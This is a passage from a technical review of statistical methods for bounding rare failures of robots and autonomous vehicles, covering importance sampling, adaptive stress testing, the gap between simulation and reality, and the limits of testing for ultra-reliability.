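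Whether the theoretical variance is finite can be a poor guide to how many runs an estimate needs. If the engineers narrow the proposal around 4 to a standard deviation of 0.6, the variance becomes infinite. With failures at one edge, about 240 runs would still give a 10% error, because the infinite part comes from jolts above about 24, which will never occur. The original proposal has a finite variance even when the arm can fail at both edges, but would then need about 10¹⁷ runs for the same error. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict their proposals to ones with finite variance, but warn that this alone doesn't make an estimate stable with a limited number of runs. They also search widely for failures before fitting the proposal. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*,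 Gao and Karniadakis (2025) mix in a distribution that produces extreme inputs more often, and reduce its share as the search proceeds.

### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

A more cautious approach is to keep some plain simulation in the mixture. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their runs from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the conditions of use. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which lets them prove an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is no more than

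*p̂* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*n*) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(*n* − 1)(1 − α)),

where *p̂* is the weighted estimate and *V* is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

They tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound was 0.0138. The exact method for plain simulation gave a bound of 0.0143. The true value was about 0.0137, estimated from 100 million plain runs.

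That is a tighter bound on a failure that happens in more than 1% of runs. The formula is much less useful for rare failures. At 95% confidence, its last term is at least 8.6/*n* even if *V* is zero, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* when plain simulation produces no failures.

A better formula could reduce the 8.6, but not below about 3 unless the engineers assume something about where failures occur. Any proposal that samples some conditions more often than they occur in use must sample others less often, and an undiscovered failure could occur under those other conditions. The 450 runs are enough for the jolt example only because the engineers know that a stronger jolt is always worse.

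Other guarantees do use such assumptions. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) bounds the error using the local shape of the boundary between safe and failing inputs. The bound applies when every sample lands in a region where the weights stay moderate, which the paper shows is very likely. Li and colleagues assume a smooth boundary and a single most likely failure, and acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to verify when there are many inputs. The second assumption fails for an arm that can cross either edge of its workspace.

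### Estimating crash rates in simulated traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated stretch of California motorway with six vehicles. They learned the behaviour of the other drivers from recorded traffic, and varied it along with the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. At the strictest threshold, the results for one driving system were:

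| Method | Runs | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.3 million | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |

The 100,000 cross-entropy runs gave an estimate as precise as about 160,000 plain runs would have, but learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million. For a second system, which drove by camera, they used only 20,000 training runs, and the method needed fewer runs overall than plain simulation for the same precision.

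The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the other method's in seven of eight comparisons, made at four thresholds for each of two systems. The results aren't independent because the thresholds share runs, but drawing too few samples from an imperfect proposal distribution would produce this pattern.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved a much larger saving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at selected moments. They removed uneventful moments, which make up nearly all of ordinary traffic, from the training data, and this cut 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

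In the basic highway test, each run covered 400 metres. The car crashed about once in 6 million runs in normal traffic and once in 310 runs among the trained vehicles. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Measuring the rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs in normal traffic but 91,000 among the trained vehicles, or 2,100 times fewer. The trained vehicles also worked for a second driving system without retraining, and reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 1,000.

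Feng and colleagues could check their estimate because their simulator was fast enough for 234 million plain runs. The check mattered because one variant of their training method underestimated the crash rate, even though it looked successful because crashes became more frequent during training.

### Finding failures without estimating their probability

**Adaptive stress testing** uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way a system could fail. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances and a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

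In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while random errors shifted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple driver model often used in research crashed in 40% of its runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs.

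The second method found more varied collisions, and the position errors that caused them were more probable. Adaptive stress testing tended to find one pattern and repeat it, a problem known as mode collapse. The truck could have avoided five of the second method's nine collisions by braking. Both methods are far more useful than 2,000 uneventful runs to an engineer who wants to repair the software.

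Neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash, because both come from runs in which a program was trying to cause a collision. Knowing the most likely failure doesn't give the failure probability either. Suppose ten independent jolts, each with a standard normal distribution, act on each of two arms. The first arm fails if the first jolt exceeds 4, and the second fails if the square root of the sum of all ten squared jolts exceeds 4. The most likely failure is equally probable for both arms, but the first arm fails about once in 31,600 runs and the second about once in ten.

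An estimate would also require the right distribution of position errors. Warner and colleagues used the largest errors that a safety requirement might allow, rather than errors measured on real sensors, so that a sensor meeting the requirement should do at least as well. Under those assumptions, the 2,000 plain runs put a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the probability of a collision when a car cuts in.

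## Is the simulator accurate in the rare conditions where failures happen?

In the jolt example, the simulator draws jolts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the gripper leaves its workspace when a jolt exceeds 4. Suppose the real conveyor's jolts have a standard deviation of 1.1. The limit is then only 3.64 standard deviations from the average, and the real failure probability is 138 in a million instead of 32, about 4.4 times as high.

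The same 10% error barely affects ordinary picks:

| Jolts stronger than | Simulator | Reality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.2% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0138% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.00027% | 9.6 |

A standard deviation estimated from *n* measurements has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2*n*). With 200 measurements, that is 5%. A 10% error in the standard deviation is then two standard errors, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate has about an even chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 400 measurements.

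If the engineers measure the jolt on each of their 60 physical picks and get a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.85 to 1.22. Over that range, the failure probability rises from about one in 840,000 to one in 1,900.

Running more simulations doesn't bring the estimate closer to the real failure probability, which is 138 in a million. With 450 importance-sampling runs, the 95% interval is about 25 to 38 in a million. With 45,000 runs, it narrows to between 31 and 32.3 in a million.

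The simulator can also be wrong about extreme jolts even when its standard deviation is almost exactly right. Suppose a roller sticks on one pick in a thousand, and the standard deviation of the jolts triples on those picks. The standard deviation over all picks rises only to 1.004, but the failure probability rises to 123 in a million. The roller has a 94% chance of never sticking during the 60 physical picks.

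### What ordinary runs leave out

Engineers usually calibrate a simulator by adjusting its settings until it reproduces ordinary runs, but this can't correct a setting that has no effect on those runs. For example, a car travelling at 72 km/h and braking gently, at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, stops in 68 metres whether its tyres can grip with a force of 90% or 70% of the car's weight, so gentle stops can't show which value is right. In an emergency stop, the car needs 23 metres with the higher grip and 29 metres with the lower.

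Contact between objects causes similar trouble. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the main formulas that simulators use for contact and friction, and finds that some common ones can severely widen the sim-to-real gap. If an arm holds every package firmly, engineers get little data on how packages slip.

For sensors, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small physical car with its simulated copy. The study tested two driving systems, a neural network that steered from camera images and a conventional planner that detected obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner. It counted collisions and lane departures as failures.

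| Course | Driving system | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Both | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hard | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hard | Lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| New room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator agreed perfectly with the physical trials on the easy course, but on the hard course it predicted too many failures for one system and too few for the other. Testing only the easy course would have missed these errors. When the researchers gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so its earlier failures had come from faulty detection.

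People are even harder to simulate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, point out that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, some swerve and others freeze. Data on those moments is scarce. A large study of everyday American driving recorded only one or two thousand crashes over millions of miles, and most of them were minor.

They also warn that simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently. Suppose low grip, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of situations. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million situations. But if low grip and poor visibility always occur together because rain causes both, all three coincide once in 10,000. A simulator that treats the conditions as independent would then make the combination a hundred times too rare, even if it got the frequency of each condition right.

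### Repeating simulated tests on real machines

The direct check is to repeat simulated tests physically, including tests that the system passed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car turning right as a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated runs.

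They then chose seven cases to repeat on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two cases had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe. The unsafe cases produced five unsafe runs out of eight, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The safe cases produced one unsafe run out of 15. In that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

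Counted by run, there were three false alarms and one missed failure. The false alarms are partly due to chance. The danger was real in both unsafe cases, since each led to at least two unsafe runs out of four on the track.

The missed failure matters more than it seems to, because 98% of the simulated runs were safe. If 62.5% of the simulated failures were real, they would make up 1.25% of all runs. Missed failures would be just as common if only 1.3% of the simulated passes were unsafe on the track. The 15 track runs can't rule out a rate as high as 28%, even if they were independent and representative. (Ten of them repeated cases close to failure, so the true rate for ordinary passes is probably lower than the observed one in 15.)

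Simulation missed many more failures in a rover experiment. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), a search program looked for small changes to the camera image that would make the rover leave its track. The researchers ran 60 of these changes twice in simulation and compared the results with the physical rover's. The rover failed in 58 of the 61 cases where the simulator predicted failure, but also in 28 of the 59 where it predicted success. The physical track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the missed failures.

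A simulator can predict too few failures under one disturbance and too many under another. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steered a one-sixteenth-scale car. Every network drove 50 ordinary laps without leaving the track, both in simulation and in reality. The researchers then degraded the camera images with blur, noise, fog and other effects, in 285 combinations of network, effect and severity. The simulated car failed in 197 combinations and the real car in 206. Although these totals are similar, the simulated car passed in 25 combinations where the real car failed, and failed in about 18 where the real car passed.

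With adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead the network, the simulator produced only false alarms. The researchers suggest that natural variation in real images weakens the attack. They trained separate versions of each network on simulated and real images, so some of the differences may come from the training.

| | Simulated failures repeated | False alarms | Simulated passes repeated | Missed failures |
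|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian dummy | 8 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Rover | 61 | 3 | 59 | 28 |
| Small car, degraded images | about 200 | about 18 | 86 | 25 |
| Small car, adversarial images | 32 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Some studies physically repeat only the tests that failed in simulation. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to find small changes in an object's shape that would make a robot arm fail. On a real arm, these changes cut the success rate from 90% to as little as 22.5%. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), four of six faults found in simulated drones also appeared in real flights, and the other two came from differences between the simulator and reality. Such checks can show whether a simulated failure is real, but they can't reveal failures that the simulator missed, because they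 leave out the tests that the system passed in simulation.

Engineers who can repeat only some of the passes should start with the least secure ones. Stocco and colleagues measured how much a network's steering predictions varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. The half of the simulated passes with the most variation contained 21 of the 25 missed failures. The missed failure on the test track also came from a case close to simulated failures.

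### When simulators disagree

Comparing simulators is cheaper than running a physical test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Unless chance explains the difference, at least one simulator must be wrong about that road.

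One method searches for failures that occur in several simulators, on the assumption that these are more likely to be real. This should reduce false alarms, but it could discard a real failure that only one simulator models correctly.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified simulators with slower, more detailed ones on 592 scenarios. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so nearly all the agreement was on passes. The simplified simulators caught only 11% of the failures that the detailed ones reported for one system and 25% for the other.

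The researchers trained a program to predict when the simplified and detailed simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only when the program predicted a disagreement. They later checked a sample of the scenarios that had been run only in the simplified simulator and had passed. When rerun in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a highway test. The study included no physical runs, so these count as missed failures only relative to the detailed simulator.

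Disagreement between simulators helps show where to run physical trials, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because simulators can share an error. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three popular simulators with recordings of a cube tossed onto a table. The simulators reproduced impacts without a bounce surprisingly well, but generally failed to reproduce bouncing. If two simulators each miss 20% of real failures independently, both miss the same 4%, but this rises to 20% if the same faulty contact formula causes all their misses.

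*Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either did alone. The digital twin is itself a simulation, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that such results don't show that simulation agrees with physical outcomes.

### Staging the dangerous conditions

A few physical trials can support a much stronger claim if engineers concentrate them where failures can happen. They first divide the conditions of use into groups, called **strata**, and then reweight as before. If stratum *k* has a share *w*ₖ of all runs and a failure probability *p*ₖ, the overall failure probability is

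*p* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Suppose a worker reaches into the arm's workspace once in 10,000 picks, and the engineers want to bound the probability that the arm strikes someone. They stage 300 reaches with a dummy hand, and the arm stops in time on every one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a strike during a reach is 1%. The bound per pick is

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 3 million picks for the same bound, and those picks would include about 300 reaches. If the arm struck the dummy once in the 300 trials, the bound would rise to about 1.6 in a million.

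Staging is still slow. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and another half-day for about 25 runs. At about 25 runs a day, including setup, 300 trials would take 12 days.

The engineers may want to divide the reaches further, for example by lighting, with 80% in good light and 20% in poor light. If no trial in either stratum ends in a strike, the 95% bound on the total is three times the largest *w*ₖ/*n*ₖ, where *n*ₖ is the number of trials in stratum *k*. With 240 trials in good light and 60 in poor light, the bound is still one in a million. With 150 of each, it rises to 1.6 in a million, because good light accounts for most of the reaches but gets only half the trials.

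The calculation ignores the other 9,999 picks in every 10,000 because the arm can't strike a worker who isn't within reach. It wouldn't work for dropped packages, because the arm can drop one on any pick. If the engineers had only 60 ordinary trials without a drop to cover the remaining picks, the bound on the overall drop rate would be about 4.9%, however many reaches they staged.

### Frequency, realism and unlisted dangers

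The accuracy of the bound depends on the estimate of how often workers reach in. If cameras record five reaches in 50,000 picks, the observed frequency is one in 10,000, but the 95% upper bound is about one in 4,800, which raises the bound on strikes to 2.1 in a million. The combined confidence is also only 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong. With 50 reaches in 500,000 picks, the upper bound on the frequency would be only 27% above the observed value. The engineers can collect this data without anyone being hurt, but they have to keep collecting it, since workers may reach in more often as they get used to the arm.

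The staged reaches also have to resemble real ones. If a tenth of real reaches are quick grabs that the engineers never staged, the arm could strike the worker on every one of them. The bound per reach would then be 10.9% instead of 1%, and the bound per pick about 11 in a million. Limited equipment can cause such omissions. Fremont and colleagues' platform couldn't start the pedestrian dummy automatically, so an operator started it after a countdown. They left out some simulated failures in which the pedestrian set off late, because these were harder to stage.

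Mixed reality, in which a real car drives with virtual obstacles added to its sensor data, can make dangerous scenes easier to stage. Lambertenghi, Valdez and Stocco also tested their car this way. The number of failures matched the fully physical tests on every course, including those where the ordinary simulator had been wrong, though each comparison had at most eight runs. A virtual pedestrian can safely step in front of the car, but programmers still have to decide how the pedestrian reacts.

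Finally, engineers can't stage a danger they haven't thought of. Suppose that once in a million picks a package bursts, and the arm flings part of it at a worker standing outside the workspace. That danger alone would be as frequent as strikes at their upper bound, and no number of staged reaches would reveal it. To rule out all unlisted dangers of that frequency through ordinary operation, the engineers would again need about 3 million picks without an injury.

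## How closely must a simulator match reality before its safety results carry over?

Every real failure is either one that the simulator also predicts or a missed failure. The predicted ones can't be more common than simulated failures overall. So if μ is the probability of a missed failure, and *r* and *s* are again the real and simulated failure probabilities, then

*r* ≤ *s* + μ.

For any simulator, however crude, the real failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus μ, the probability that a trial fails in reality but succeeds in simulation. In the 60 pairs from the improved warehouse simulator, the real arm failed five times and the simulator missed one of those failures, which puts the 95% upper bound on μ at 7.7%. If the simulated failure probability is 7%, the upper bound on the real one is 14.7%. Five failures in 60 physical trials would give a bound of 16.7%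 without any simulator, so the simulator helps a little.

Pairing simulated and physical trials stops helping when failures are rare. Suppose the simulated arm never strikes a worker, however many runs the engineers try, so the simulated failure rate *s* is zero. Every real strike is then a missed failure, and the engineers have to use paired trials to bound μ, the rate of missed failures. By the rule of three, *n* pairs without a missed failure give a bound of about 3/*n*. Sixty pairs give a bound of 4.9%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million physical trials, as many as the engineers would need without a simulator. To do better, they have to assume something about how the simulator and reality differ.

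### Comparing whole distributions

The **total variation distance** between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If *D* is the distance between the distributions of simulated and real runs, then

*r* ≤ *s* + *D*,

because failure is one of those events.

Differences in ordinary events can make *D* much larger than the error in the failure probability. In the jolt example, the standard deviation is 1 in the simulator and 1.1 in reality. Jolts weaker than about 1.05 account for 70.5% of simulated jolts and 65.9% of real ones, so *D* is 4.6%. The bound on the real failure probability is therefore 4.6%, over 300 times the true value of 0.0138%.

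Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use an assumed *D* to calculate a region that should contain the real system's path. If *D* is 2% and the region has to contain 95% of real paths, they make it large enough to contain about 97% of simulated ones. The method can't work unless the permitted failure probability is larger than *D*. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimates a distance of about 0.129 in one case study, so this kind of guarantee couldn't show that the failure probability there is below about 12.9%.

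Total variation can also exaggerate harmless differences. If the real arm always put packages down exactly one millimetre to the left of the predicted spot, and nothing else varied, *D* would be 100%. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection to measuring the gap with divergences, which can be infinite for two systems whose paths are always close.

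### Comparing costs

Vincent and colleagues compare only one number per run, its cost, such as how near the gripper came to the edge of its workspace. Write *F*(*x*) for the share of runs with a cost of at most *x*. Their bounds tolerate a shift of α, meaning that

*F*(*x*) in simulation − *F*(*x*) in reality ≤ α for every *x*.

If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the real failure rate *r* is at most the simulated rate *s* plus α, the allowance for the gap between simulation and reality. The engineers calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound from simulated runs and add α. Ten thousand simulated picks without a failure give a bound of 0.03%, and an α of 1% raises it to 1.03%. For other costs, they add α to the percentile instead. With the same α, they find a cost that 95% of real runs stay below by taking the bound for the 96th percentile in simulation.

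A safety guarantee based on simulation can fail if it ignores even a small difference between the simulator and reality. Suppose a robot arm's real failure probability is just above 1% per pick, but half a percentage point lower in the simulator. The arm then has a 22% chance of completing 299 simulated picks without a failure, instead of the 5% the test was meant to allow.

Vincent and colleagues tested their corrected bounds on a simulated walking robot, using altered starting conditions to represent reality. The bounds held as often as promised whenever the actual shift was within the allowance, α. They tested allowances of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, but acknowledge that choosing α for a real problem may be hard.

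Measuring α is expensive. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the cost distribution observed in *n* runs is everywhere within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

of the true one. To get within 0.001 at 95% confidence, the engineers need ln(40)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million real runs. (If they need to rule out errors in only one direction, 1.5 million are enough.) Getting within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion.

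A direct test needs 2,995 failure-free trials to bound the failure probability at 0.1%. Bounding the cost distribution takes hundreds of times more trials because the inequality must hold for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest, as well as the extremes.

### Leaving a margin for error

Engineers can also require the simulated arm to keep a safety margin, such as always staying at least 3 centimetres inside its workspace. If the real gripper then stays within 3 centimetres of its simulated path, it can't cross the edge of the workspace.

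Qin and colleagues prove that if the simulated system stays safe by a given margin with probability at least 1 − *a*, and the simulated and real paths stay within that margin of each other with probability at least 1 − *b*, then the real system is safe with probability at least 1 − *a* − *b*. The measure of safety must not change abruptly when the path changes slightly, so distance from an edge qualifies but a simple pass or fail doesn't.

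The engineers still have to estimate *b* from paired runs. If the paths never separate by more than 3 centimetres in 60 pairs, the 95% upper bound on *b* is again 4.9%. Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, which gives a weaker guarantee. The largest separation in *n* pairs will be at least as large as the next one with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), or 98.4% for 60 pairs. This probability is an average over all the sets of pairs that the engineers might have drawn, so it can be lower for a particular set. In one test with two simulated vehicle models, the researchers used 50 pairs to set limits that should cover 95% of separations. On 1,000 new pairs, the limits covered 98.7% of separations by one measure of distance and 93.7% by another. Even with this weaker guarantee, it would take about a million pairs to bring the chance of a larger separation down to one in a million.

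Assuming a shape for the distribution of errors greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. Suppose the separation towards the edge is normally distributed around zero, and 60 pairs give a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. Because of sampling error, the true standard deviation could be about 6.1 millimetres. A 30-millimetre error would then be 4.9 standard deviations from the average, and the probability of an error at least that large would be about 0.4 in a million.

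But if the standard deviation triples on one pick in a thousand, as it did with the sticking roller, such errors happen about 23 times in a million picks, and the 60 pairs would probably not show the increase.

### Bounding the model's error one step at a time

Another approach checks the simulator's predictions over a fraction of a second instead of a whole run. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) applies it to small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. The paper models both kinds of robot with the same three equations for position and direction.

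The researchers sent each robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its position and direction one time step later with the model's prediction. They took the largest error as the limit. With 600 samples from the wheeled robots, they could be 95% confident that the limit covered at least 99.5% of such errors. With 100 samples from the four-legged robot, the figure was 97%. A test with the same number of trials and no failures would give the same percentages for the success rate.

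They then added a random error, up to the limit, to the model at every step and adjusted the controllers until simulations showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of runs would succeed. All 40 tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one succeeded. On their own, those tests put upper bounds of 7.2% and 26% on the failure probabilities, so they are consistent with the 99% claim but too few to confirm it.

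The guarantee on the model's error covers only one step, but a run could last 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps exceed the limit independently, 63% of 200-step runs will contain at least one step that does. To keep the share of such runs below 1% without assuming independence, the engineers would need about 60,000 samples. If every 200-step run supplied 200 independent samples, they would need 300 runs, about as many as they would need to test a 1% bound directly.

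The method can still save work, because one set of samples can serve many controllers and obstacle layouts. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot without repeating the measurements. Reusing samples this way assumes that the random places and commands represent what a controller will do. A controller that often makes the kind of sharp turn that caused the largest 0.5% of errors could exceed the limit many times in a run.

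The simulations also assume that the errors at different steps are independent and spread evenly within the limit. A real robot with a worn wheel may drift in the same direction at every step. Without steering corrections, 200 errors at the limit in one direction would carry it about 24 times as far off course as 200 random errors typically would. Sensor feedback would correct much of this drift, but the simulations don't test whether it would correct enough. Engineers can avoid this assumption by checking the worst possible sequence of errors, though many useful controllers would fail that check.

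### Relying on smoothness

If similar conditions always produce similar errors, engineers can draw conclusions about untested conditions. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) searched for the commanded speed at which a four-legged robot differed most from its simulator. Subtracting that largest gap from the simulator's worst average safety margin gives a lower limit on the real robot's worst average margin.

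In the laboratory, the limit was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. A negative margin means that the robot misses its speed requirements. The real robot's worst run scored −0.045, probably because its battery was losing voltage. On grass, sand and a ramp, the robot failed because it slipped. The search assumes a maximum rate at which the gap can change with speed. If the robot slipped only within a very narrow range of speeds, a search that assumed the wrong maximum could miss it.

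A **simulation-gap function** bounds the model's error separately for each state and command. Engineers run the model and a more detailed simulator from many starting states, chosen so that every possible state is within ε of a tested one, and measure the gap between the results. If the gap can't change faster than a rate *L* from one state to another, the gap at an untested state is at most *L*ε larger than at the nearest tested state. Engineers then look for a controller that is safe for every error within the bound, using the model and its error bound together as a simple formal world model.

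Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, introduced the method for simulators with no randomness. When they later ran the resulting controller in a simulator with random variation, a wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. Their 2026 paper, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allowed for this variation by repeating each test 1,000 times and bounding the average gap. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

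The stated guarantee of 95.95% covers the average path, not each individual run. It also depends on limits for *L* and for the random variation, which the researchers estimated from data. A wheel that suddenly loses grip would break the smoothness assumption, and an estimate of *L* from places with good grip wouldn't reveal the problem.

Relying on smoothness also requires many samples. At the spacing Sangeerth and colleagues give, covering every position and direction would take at least 4.9 million starting states. Running each of the 441 commands 1,000 times from every state would take about 2 trillion simulated steps. Their reported 8.7 hours of data collection can't have covered all of these, although many positions on a uniform floor are equivalent.

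In this experiment, the detailed simulator stood in for reality, as it did in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), which represents the gap with a neural network. Engineers would have to bound the gap between the detailed simulator and a physical robot before either result could apply to that robot. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real robots to future work.

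Small errors at each step can also add up to a large one. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that the expected real cost is at most the expected simulated cost plus an average of

γ*LW*/(1 − γ).

Here *W* is the distance between the simulated and real predictions for the next state, and *L* limits how fast the expected future cost can change from one state to another. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later costs. If γ is 0.99, the formula multiplies *LW* by 99. To keep the extra term below one in a million, *LW* would have to be below about one in 100 million.

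As and colleagues point out that engineers can estimate *L* and *W* only with data from the real system. When engineers have no such data, the team's method instead uses the differences between the predictions of simulators with different physical settings. Its controllers kept two real robots within their safety limits. But if the simulators share an error, their predictions can match and still be wrong.

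### What tens, hundreds and thousands of trials can reach

The table gives the lowest failure probability that each method can rule out at 95% confidence. It assumes that the simulated system never fails and that the physical data show no problem.

| What the engineers bound | 60 trials | 600 trials | 6,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures, or path errors larger than the margin | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
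| The whole cost distribution | 17.5% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Model errors over a 200-step run, with one sampled step per trial | no bound | no useful bound | 10% |

Tens of trials can support a target of about 5%, hundreds a target of 1% or a little lower, and thousands a target of 0.1%. A target of one in a million requires an added assumption, such as normally distributed errors. With 60 trials, that assumption has to cover a factor of about 50,000, from 5% down to one in a million, so engineers need evidence for it beyond those trials.

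## Can testing alone ever bound rare catastrophic failures?

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million picks takes about 3 million physical trials, and life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have to be much safer than that. They require **ultra-reliability**, a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that software is this reliable.

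Their example is a system that may fail in only one of every billion 10-hour missions. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or 10 billion hours. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
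| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the target would take 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

### Finding and fixing faults

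Software usually improves during testing because programmers repair the faults they find. A **reliability growth model** fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extends it to estimate the failure rate of the latest one. If engineers could trust the curve, they wouldn't have to test that version for billions of hours.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how long it would take to test and repair software until it failed only once in a billion missions. At ten inputs a second, which is typical of flight control, that target equals a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. In one program, the probability fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve predicted that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000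 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports similar diminishing returns in real projects. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated average time to the next failure less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one improves the failure rate less.

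Littlewood's most serious objection, which applies even to modest targets, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that fault could make the software worse by any amount. The curve describes earlier repairs, so it can't show that the latest one went well. The cautious approach is to count only the failure-free operation since the last repair, which means testing the final version.

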